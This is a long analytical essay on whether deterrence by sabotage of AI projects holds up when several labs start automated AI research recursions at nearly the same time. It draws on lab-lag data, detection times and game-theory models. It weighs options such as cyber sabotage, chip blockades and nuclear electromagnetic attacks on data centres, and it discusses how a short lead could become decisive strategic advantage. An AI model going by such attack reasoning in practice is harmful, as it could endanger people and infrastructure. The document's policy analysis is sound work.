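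Agents do much better when someone has defined success for them. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

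How close the labs are to the trigger therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles that experiment. Favaro and Clark think most of it does, because great new ideas arrive years apart and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to a broad recursion. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended, and outsiders can't find out.

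### What the labs share, and what they don't

Epoch AI has drawn up a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, and OpenAI uses its six main headings to sort what its agents do. The headings are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's use of agents grew under all six, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text that the agents produced. (A plan can be short and still matter more than a thousand pages of code, so the amount of text is a crude measure.)

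The labs now largely share the ability to automate building and running. Anthropic and OpenAI have both automated much of this work, and the Princeton researchers could buy much the same ability from either of them. People still make most of the decisions everywhere that anyone has looked. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and another copy of Claude judged the model's suggested next step better than the human's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A lab with excellent researchers will therefore lose more by handing over its decisions than a lab with mediocre ones, and the mediocre lab might be tempted to do it sooner.

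Labs with identical tools can move at very different speeds if they differ even slightly in how much of the work people still do. Suppose agents do their part of the work 100 times faster than people could. A lab where people still have to do 10% of the original work at the old pace would speed up its research about 9 times, while a lab that has cut the human part to 5% would speed up about 17 times. These numbers are invented, but both Anthropic and its sceptics invoke the principle, known as Amdahl's law. Chips, unreleased models and private records of past experiments would add further differences.

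A lab also has to choose to cross the threshold. Any company could already tell its staff to stop reading results and let agents pick the next experiment. With enough agents, this would look like a recursion from outside, but on the evidence of 2026 it would mostly waste computing power. Companies will seriously consider making that choice once agents have better research judgment, which labs may not all acquire at the same time. If judgment improves a little with each commercial release, every developer that can buy the releases will benefit. If one company finds a way to train it and keeps the resulting model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, that company could cross alone. The others would follow when it sold the model or when they worked out the method.

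## How close together would the crossings be?

If one company crossed alone, a deterrer would have a single target until others crossed. Whether that was long enough would depend on how quickly the deterrer could respond. A three-month lead is plenty for a state that can detect a crossing and act on it in three weeks, but if the state needs six months, the others will have crossed before it acts. The definition depends on response time because the same crossings can be simultaneous for a slow deterrer and well separated for a quick one.

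### How long a response would take

One recent inspection gives a rough idea of how long detection alone might take. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic cooperated but did not give METR unrestricted access. A foreign intelligence agency would have to obtain the same material by spying, but it could watch the company all year and might steal documents that METR never saw.

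Outsiders who rely on published findings would learn much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

People with good access to a company can still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it meets when AI has plausibly doubled its overall rate of progress compared with the best sustained rate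 from before AI contributed much. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on METR's report and concludes that Anthropic had probably met it already. These thresholds are much lower than an intelligence recursion, but a government trying to date a recursion would face the same kind of dispute with worse information.

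After detecting a crossing, the deterring state still has to decide and act. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little prompting to spy on rival projects and prepare attacks on their data centres. A state that had done this, and had agreed in advance what would count as a crossing, might respond within days of confirming one, while a state that started planning only then could need months.

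Preparation doesn't help if the agency doesn't notice the crossing. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Much of DeepSeek's progress had come from better algorithms, which are harder to spot than a new data centre.

The faster a recursion produces superintelligence, the faster the response has to be. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections that this would take months to years. They say Abecassis worries that it could take only days to weeks, but MIRI's critique gives no such figure.

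If a recursion takes two weeks, a deterrer that needs three months to act will be too late to stop even a single secret project, so it doesn't matter how many others have crossed. If a recursion takes a year, the same deterrer can act in time, but other developers may cross during those three months. The objection from simultaneous crossing therefore applies to deterrers that are fast enough to interrupt a recursion but too slow to act before the next developer starts one.

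### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag as the time since the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's latest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

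Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Counting from that date, the lag at release would have been 52 days.

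Because the best open-weight model is Chinese, Raschka's figure is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. Other measures of that gap vary widely. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four months.

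Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst measured how far Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was behind the US frontier in July 2026. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 was very good at coding. It was much weaker at research-level mathematics, where it still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

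A recursion needs both coding and research judgment. Judgment currently seems to be the labs' bottleneck, so the longer lags are probably the better guide.

Tests of particular skills also tend to give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

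Public test scores may understate how far behind the followers are, because followers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

### The leading American companies

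The top American companies are closer to one another. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September, so Google was less than two months behind that model.

The gap widened in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, eight points above Google's model. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points would take about seven months at that pace. But Epoch AI also reported in May that an average gap of eight points between open and closed models corresponded to a lag of only four months. The gap widened because Anthropic had released a model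 and Google had not yet responded with one, not because Google had fallen four to seven months behind in a few weeks.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an uncertainty range of about 149 to 157. At 14 points a year, that range covers about seven months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between companies is well within the margin of error. Longer trends are not much more reliable. In July the pseudonymous analyst found that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by only 14, yet the two companies were level in October.

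### What public releases hide

A company crosses the trigger inside its own laboratory, possibly with a model that nobody outside has used. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models. Anthropic's employees, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before the public could buy anything comparable. (The February version may have differed from the one that Anthropic later announced.)

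Gaps between public releases match the true gaps between developers only if every developer holds its models back for equally long. Suppose a leader keeps a model for fifteen weeks before releasing it, a follower keeps its own for two, and the follower's model comes out thirteen weeks after the leader's. The public gap is three months, but the true gap is 13 + 15 − 2 = 26 weeks, or six months. If the follower holds its model back longer than the leader does, the public gap overstates the true one. The pseudonymous analyst thinks the American companies hold back more, partly because they test for safety more thoroughly and partly because the law on releasing very capable models is uncertain.

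The usual lags are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a deterrer needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two lags are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same steady rate. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking lag on the ECI was about five months, but the same analyst expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview was announced. A projection from the trend for all Chinese developers gave eleven months.

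Moonshot may have beaten this forecast. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which the analyst considers roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but eight months after Anthropic's own staff got their version. Staff access is the better starting point for estimating when a lab might begin a recursion. The result might also differ on the ECI.

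Crossing dates also depend on chips and company decisions, so companies with equally good models might cross at different times. Still, these figures suggest that the leading American companies would cross within a few months of one another, and that the first Chinese company would follow perhaps six to eleven months after the leader. A deterrer that needs four months to act would then find that several American companies had crossed the threshold, but probably no Chinese ones.

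### When the first crossing might come

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a milestone similar to the automation trigger, which they call a superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is not quite the same as starting a recursion, because the company could still keep people in charge.

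In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expected the milestone to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the two milestones could be months apart, at the short end of the range that Hendrycks and Khoja cite.

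The main reason for the change was METR's inspection of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the most aggressive of their earlier models, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. But METR's estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

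The group's methods give dates for the milestone from February 2027 to mid-2028. This range of about sixteen months is longer than most of the measured lags between developers, but it does not mean the crossings would be sixteen months apart, because much of the uncertainty is about things that affect every developer. If research judgment proves harder to automate than Lifland and colleagues expect, for example, all the crossings will come later but may be just as close together.

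A general speedup would bring the crossings closer together. A follower that is eight ECI points short of the trigger and gains 14 points a year needs about seven months to reach it, or three and a half if AI doubles its pace. If only the leader has sped up, the follower still needs about seven months, and the leader will have pulled further ahead before crossing.

Nobody outside the companies knows which of these is happening, since METR has published no comparable inspection of OpenAI or Google. Its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models, which may mean those labs have sped up less than Anthropic. Theft could also close the gap. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

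### Counting the crossings

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers cross the threshold 1, 3, 4 and 7 months after the leader. The deterrer starts its response when the leader crosses. If it takes two months to act, two developers, including the leader, will be past the threshold by then. If it takes six months, four will be. To face only the leader, it would have to act within a month.

A general speedup could make this worse. If every developer progressed twice as fast and the gaps between crossings halved, the last developer would cross after three and a half months, and a deterrer that needed six months to act would face all five developers.

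The deterrer may not know how many developers have crossed. Suppose it takes four months to detect any crossing and another two to decide and act. In month four it detects the leader's crossing and begins to plan an attack on one project. In month five it detects the second developer's crossing. By the time it acts in month six, two more have crossed without its knowledge, one of them three months earlier, so it knows of only two of the four targets.

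### Telling who crossed first

Even a deterrer that knows about every crossing may put them in the wrong order. Let two developers cross *g* months apart. Suppose that the deterrer's estimate of each date has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*, so that about two-thirds of its estimates fall within *s* months of the truth. The difference between the two estimates then has mean *g* and standard deviation *s*√2. The deterrer ranks the two correctly whenever this difference has the right sign, and the chance of that is

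Φ(*g* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the results for three levels of error.

| True gap between crossings | *s* = 1 month | *s* = 3 months | *s* = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 76% | 59% | 55% |
| 3 months | 98% | 76% | 64% |
| 6 months | over 99% | 92% | 76% |

An error of three months is a guess, but the disputes over Anthropic's thresholds make it a reasonable one. With that error, a deterrer could be fairly confident that an American company had crossed before a Chinese one six months behind, but it would do only a little better than chance at ranking two American companies a month apart. Among all five developers in the illustration, it would correctly identify the leader about 48% of the time.

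Inspections could help a great deal, since cutting the error from three months to one raises the chance of correctly ordering two crossings three months apart from 76% to 98%. The table may also be too pessimistic because it treats the errors as independent. A deterrer that misunderstands what a recursion looks like might date every crossing two months late, which would leave the order unchanged. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 76% rises to 84%.

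Unequal secrecy has the opposite effect. If the leader hides its work so well that the deterrer usually dates the leader's crossing three months late, a three-month lead disappears from the estimates, and the deterrer is equally likely to name the leader or the follower as the first to cross.

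## What becomes of a threat when many have crossed the line?

A deterrer that finds several developers past the trigger can attack all of them, none of them, the one in front, or the one easiest to reach. The developers it doesn't attack will try to work out from its choice what gets a developer attacked, and will use the answer to decide whether to stop or carry on.

An attack on one company can't warn the others unless they recognise it as an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true for a company that knows it is the only one to have crossed. But if six have crossed and one suffers setbacks,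 the other five will be deterred only if they realise that the setbacks were a penalty and know what it was for. An open attack makes this clearer but carries a greater risk of war.

### The deterrer's four options

Attacking everyone who crossed the line would show developers most clearly that crossing it leads to attack, provided that the deterrer spared any company that had held back, but it would also be the most dangerous option. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that crippling the American AI industry with physical attacks would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks". He adds that American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage attacks on that scale. Smaller attacks are easier to deny but may do less damage.

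The deterrer could save effort by attacking something that every developer needs. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, though chips already in data centres would keep running. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years. Neither attack requires the deterrer to choose a company, but both also hurt companies that held back, so they give nobody a reason to hold back. As more developers cross the threshold, disabling one achieves less, and a deterrer may be more tempted by attacks that hit all of them.

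The deterrer could attack nobody, which could be sensible if no developer is far enough ahead to dominate the others. Delaney suggests that China might not attack if it expected to follow closely behind the United States, since there would be no decisive lead to prevent. But developers would learn that it is safe to cross together, and they might discount the next threat too. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that American officials might take a threat against AI projects for another bluff. If companies can foresee that the deterrer will do nothing, the threat won't stop them from crossing in the first place.

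*Attacking the leader* stops the most advanced project but gives the lead to whoever was second. If the second company is in the same country, that country has lost little. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might accept an exchange in which "it trades its rook for an opponent's queen", sacrificing its own AI projects to ruin better ones. That exchange looks much less attractive if the opponent has three other projects of similar strength. Other developers would also learn to stay second or hide their progress.

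Attacking whoever is easiest to reach takes the least effort, but companies would learn to harden their data centres instead of holding back as the deterrer wanted. It would also undermine MAIM's proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where saboteurs could damage them with less loss of life. A company that followed this advice would be the first attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening is expensive and would leave a rival with less to spend on research. Hardening would slow the race a little, but the deterrer would face better-protected targets.

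### When the deterrer's own labs have crossed

All four options look worse if the deterrer's own companies are running recursions, because the deterrer then has its own data centres to lose and its motives are harder to read. Mueller points out that a state that already had very advanced AI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage. The victims could not easily tell that attack from one meant to enforce a rule against automated research.

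*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A state that tried to deter its rivals while its own recursion was under way would be asking them to stop and to trust that promise. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

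### Diluted enforcement

The number of developers that cross the line also affects how much each has to fear. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, who studied crime policy, worked out the logic in "The Dynamics of Deterrence" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2009). Kleiman gave a shorter account in "Positive feedback and strategic enforcement" (2009), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

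Kleiman gives the example of a child who throws a spitball in class. If the class is otherwise quiet, the teacher can deal with it at once, and everyone learns that nobody gets away with throwing spitballs. If two other children are fighting at the time, the teacher is too busy to react, and everyone learns that they can get away with it. The same class and teacher can settle into either pattern, depending on what happens early on.

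A deterrer with limited means could face the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six developers. Crossing the trigger is worth 3 to each of them, an attack that disables a project costs its owner 10, and the deterrer can disable one project. (The numbers are invented, and the scale differs from the one used earlier.) If *n* developers cross and the deterrer picks one at random, each expects to lose 10/*n*, so crossing is worth

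3 − 10/*n*

and this is positive once *n* is four or more. The table also shows what happens if the deterrer can disable two projects.

| Developers that cross | Value of crossing, one attack available | Value of crossing, two attacks available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −7 |
| 2 | −2 | −7 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |

With one attack available, it is stable for all six developers to hold back and also for all six to cross, because in either case each developer does best by doing what it expects the others to do. The tipping point is low, since a developer that expects three others to cross would gain by joining them, while one that expects only two to cross would lose slightly.

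Being able to make a second attack removes the bad outcome, because crossing is then not worthwhile even if all six do it. The deterrer might never have to use either attack. Kleiman similarly concludes that more capacity to punish crime can lead to less punishment. Even a temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it shifts a group from mass violation to compliance. For example, a teacher who has a second adult in the room for a week might have a quiet class for the rest of the year. A deterrer might not have time to bring about such a shift, since one successful recursion could settle the race.

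The illustration assumes a penalty more than three times as large as the prize, which favours the deterrer. Sabotage alone would probably not do a developer that much harm. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival wrecks it. If an attack took away only the 3 the developer had gained, even a lone developer could expect to gain from crossing, as long as it had some chance of escaping attack. A penalty of 10 would have to include harm to other things the developer or its government values, so the deterrer would be relying on punishment as well as denial.

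Two stable outcomes can also arise when the deterrer has more than enough weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, which they reject, as a game between two states. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Suppose a third state imposes a penalty of 1.5 on every racer. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other state races, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0. Each state therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do. Only a penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice in both cases.

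### Hitting whoever crosses first

Kleiman proposes a way to get compliance without more capacity to punish. In his example, Al and Bob each face a rule that costs $10 to follow and a $15 penalty for breaking it, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished, so the expected cost is $7.50 each. Both break the rule because that is less than the $10 cost of obeying.

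Then the authorities announce that if both men break the rule, they will punish Al. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender, so he obeys too. In theory the same reasoning works for any number of people.

A deterrer could copy this by announcing that it will hit whoever crosses first. In the illustration, the leader's expected loss is 10 times the probability that the deterrer identifies it, so it holds back if that probability is above 0.3. The next developer then becomes the leader and faces the same choice, and so on down to the sixth. Even with the rough dating assumed earlier, the deterrer would identify the leader of five about 48% of the time, which is more than enough.

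As before, mistaken attacks on developers that hold back make deterrence harder. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 10%, the deterrer needs to identify the leader more than 40% of the time.

If five developers have crossed and the deterrer can't tell them apart, the rule fails. Each developer has a one in five chance of being blamed, so it expects to lose 2, which is less than the 3 it gains. If the deterrer can narrow the suspects to three, the leader expects to lose 3.3 and holds back, even if the deterrer can't confidently identify it.

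One developer willing to accept an attack can also defeat the rule. Suppose the leader values crossing at 12 and crosses anyway. The deterrer uses its only attack on the leader, and the other five can then cross without penalty. Choosing the target at random would have worked better here, because a second developer considering whether to follow the leader would have faced an even chance of attack. To keep the rule working, the deterrer would need another attack in reserve for the next developer to cross.

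The deterrer could avoid having to work out when each company crossed by publishing the order in which it would attack them, much as the authorities in Kleiman's example name Al. If several companies crossed, the deterrer would attack Company A before Company B, and would only need to know whether A had crossed. But a government that published such a list of foreign companies would seem to be choosing victims rather than enforcing a rule.

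### How one aggressor can give others cover

Baliga and colleagues study a defender limited by a shortage of evidence rather than, like Kleiman's authorities, a shortage of punishments. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike, and the defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who carried it out. The defender gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one. Each attacker compares what it would gain from an attack with how much the attack would increase its risk of retaliation.

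The main result of "Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose a cyberattack could have come from any of three equally aggressive states, and the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Each has a one-third chance of being responsible. If one state becomes twice as aggressive, the chance that it was responsible rises to a half, and the chance for each of the others falls to a quarter. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 30% sure will no longer retaliate against the other two, so they have more reason to attack. American authorities say Russian military intelligence exploited this kind of suspicion when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Alexander Wolitzky, an economist who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and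 China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

This differs from diluted enforcement because suspicion is relative. If all three states become twice as aggressive, each is still a suspect with probability one-third. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, whereas the classroom example has two. By the same reasoning, a general rush across the trigger could leave a deterrer with too few weapons without making any particular developer less suspect. A developer becomes less suspect when another is conspicuously more aggressive than the rest.

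Better intelligence can also weaken deterrence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who was responsible. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. That makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can. Surveillance that showed someone in a country had started a recursion, but often implicated the wrong company, might have a similar effect.

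Baliga and colleagues also conclude that if a defender can commit in advance, it should threaten more retaliation against the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An attacker may be easy to deter because its attacks are traceable or because it has a lot to lose from retaliation. Among AI developers, this might mean threatening a company with nervous investors and well-documented research more than a secretive leader that would continue anyway. This policy gives the chosen company a reason to hold back that it wouldn't have if the defender simply attacked whoever was easiest to reach, because the penalty depends on whether the company crosses the line.

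### Where these models fit poorly

Kleiman's practical examples were a probation programme and a crackdown on drug markets. A person on probation can't retaliate as a state can. In both Kleiman's game and Baliga and colleagues' model, the exchange ends with the penalty, but a state might respond to sabotage with sabotage or missiles. The deterrer has to consider this before each attack, so a country with enough weapons to disable six projects might dare to disable only one. Fear of escalation could therefore dilute enforcement even without a shortage of weapons.

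The deterrer's evidence problem is also different. Baliga and colleagues quote William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. A large data centre also has a known location, so a deterrer would know where most of the projects were, though it would not know what was happening inside them.

Proof that one AI company has crossed the threshold does not clear its competitors, and it should make the deterrer more suspicious of any with similar models and methods. By contrast, if a cyberattack has one culprit, evidence against North Korea helps to clear Russia. One AI company might still make another's crossing harder to detect if they shared a cloud data centre, or if the deterrer had too few analysts to watch both.

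Because data centres can't move and a recursion may last for months, the deterrer can also attack them one after another. A deterrer that could disable one project a month would get through six companies' projects in half a year. If superintelligence took a year to reach, even the last company would lose its project before finishing, unless it used the delay to harden its site or its government struck back first. On this timetable, being able to attack only one project at a time matters much less. If superintelligence took only three months, three of the six companies would finish untouched.

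### Threatening a state for what its labs do

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies and open research questions, suggests that the threat of sabotage might lead countries to police their own AI developers. If it did, a state could direct its threats at other governments and leave them to deal with the companies. Beijing, for example, could hold Washington responsible for four American companies instead of having to choose among them.

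In the illustration, this reduces six targets to two. If an outside deterrer picked one of the two states at random, each would expect to lose 5, more than the 3 it gains by crossing. This assumes each state has only one project. If Beijing can disable only one of the four American projects, the United States still has three, so the threat has to cover something that matters to the country as a whole.

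Threats between states often don't require choosing which company to punish. MIRI's critique uses the defence of Taiwan as an example of deterrence, in which China faces possible American military intervention and severe economic consequences if it attacks. A similar threat against AI development would solve the problem of choosing a lab, but it would rely on punishment, which brings a greater danger of war.

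A government can also enforce a limit on its own companies much more easily than a foreign saboteur can. It could send inspectors to all four companies on the same morning, cut off their electricity, or threaten their executives with prison. Washington would therefore have little of the capacity shortage that allows mass violation in Kleiman's classroom. It would not need to make an example of one company, and each company could see that its domestic competitors had stopped too.

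A threat against a state depends on whether its government is willing and able to restrain its own companies. Without domestic enforcement, those companies have little reason to hold back, because a company that crosses keeps most of the benefit while the whole country shares the penalty. If a company expects another to cross anyway, holding back won't spare it from that penalty.

Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use very advanced AI built by a private American lab. Such doubts would make them less afraid of American domination, but also less confident that Washington could meet a demand to stop. If Washington shut down three recursions and a fourth continued in secret, Beijing would have to decide whether the American government had cheated or failed. If Beijing imposed the full penalty either way, Washington would have had little reason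 to shut down the other three.

A deterring state may not know which state to threaten. A Chinese company might rent a data centre in Malaysia, and an American one might train its models in a Persian Gulf state. The host government could cut off the power, but the company's home government would have more influence over its owners and staff. The deterring state might have to threaten both governments, and each could blame the other.

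Nor does holding states responsible remove the earlier problem that the likeliest deterrers, the United States and China, would both have crossed.

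## If everyone crosses together, does any project still threaten the others?

If American and Chinese companies have all crossed the threshold, Washington and Beijing may have less to fear from each other, and this is the best reply defenders of MAIM have to the objection. Beijing fears an American recursion mainly because it could leave China far behind. If Chinese companies are running recursions too and keeping up, the United States has no decisive lead for Beijing to prevent, so it hardly matters that Beijing's threat has no target.

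### The gap between rivals

According to this reply, no threshold would give the United States supremacy just because it crossed a week before China. As Delaney puts it, "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. An American AI that designed a better missile defence would worry Beijing much less if a Chinese AI could design a missile to get past it within weeks.

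Wildeford and Delaney cited the narrow gap between the two countries as an argument against MAIM. A commenter who defends MAIM replied under their article that the proposal already allows for this. On the commenter's own reading, neither state would have much reason to attack if both could be confident that the gap would stay small throughout development. A separate reply, whose writer refers to the proposal's authors as "we", defends recursion as a red line and doesn't mention the gap.

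OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an example of two countries. The leading country can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other country, which is permanently behind, can attack the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower does better to wait, because an attack would harm it more than being somewhat behind. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower has a stronger reason to attack.

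Based on the measured lags, the leading American companies would cross the threshold close together, and the first Chinese company would cross some months later. Parity among four American companies would not reassure the Chinese government, because China would still be behind the United States.

A state that is slightly behind might still feel safe. A commenter under Delaney's original post doubts that Chinese leaders would expect American AI to end their rule, partly because overconfident technology executives could tell them that China was only a little behind. Another commenter thinks China would steal from American projects or try to weaken them to preserve strategic parity, but would hesitate to go much further unless it feared for its sovereignty. On that view, a small gap would make missile strikes less likely but would not much reduce hacking.

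### How a short lead could become a large one

The commenter who defended MAIM also gave the main answer to the point about gaps, which is that a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability if a recursion speeds up AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same effect. If development runs ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. For comparison, Anthropic's models took only two years to go from four-minute tasks to twelve-hour ones.

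This multiplication assumes that the follower keeps its old pace while the leader speeds up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved without sudden jumps. He withdrew a key part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas (discoveries the leader has kept to itself) with a lead in calendar time. When everyone innovates faster, followers also catch up on the missing ideas faster, so calendar leads shrink.

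A hypothetical case shows how much the gap between two projects depends on the follower. The leader crosses the threshold in month 0 and then works at ten times the old pace. The follower starts three months behind. Gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| What the follower does | Gap in month 3 | Gap in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Never automates its research | 30 | 84 |
| Crosses by itself in month 3, then matches the leader's pace | 30 | 30 |
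| Gets the same speedup as the leader from month 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Steals the leader's latest model in month 2, then matches its pace | 0 | 0 |
| Steals the model in month 2, but has chips for only four times the old pace | 6 | 42 |

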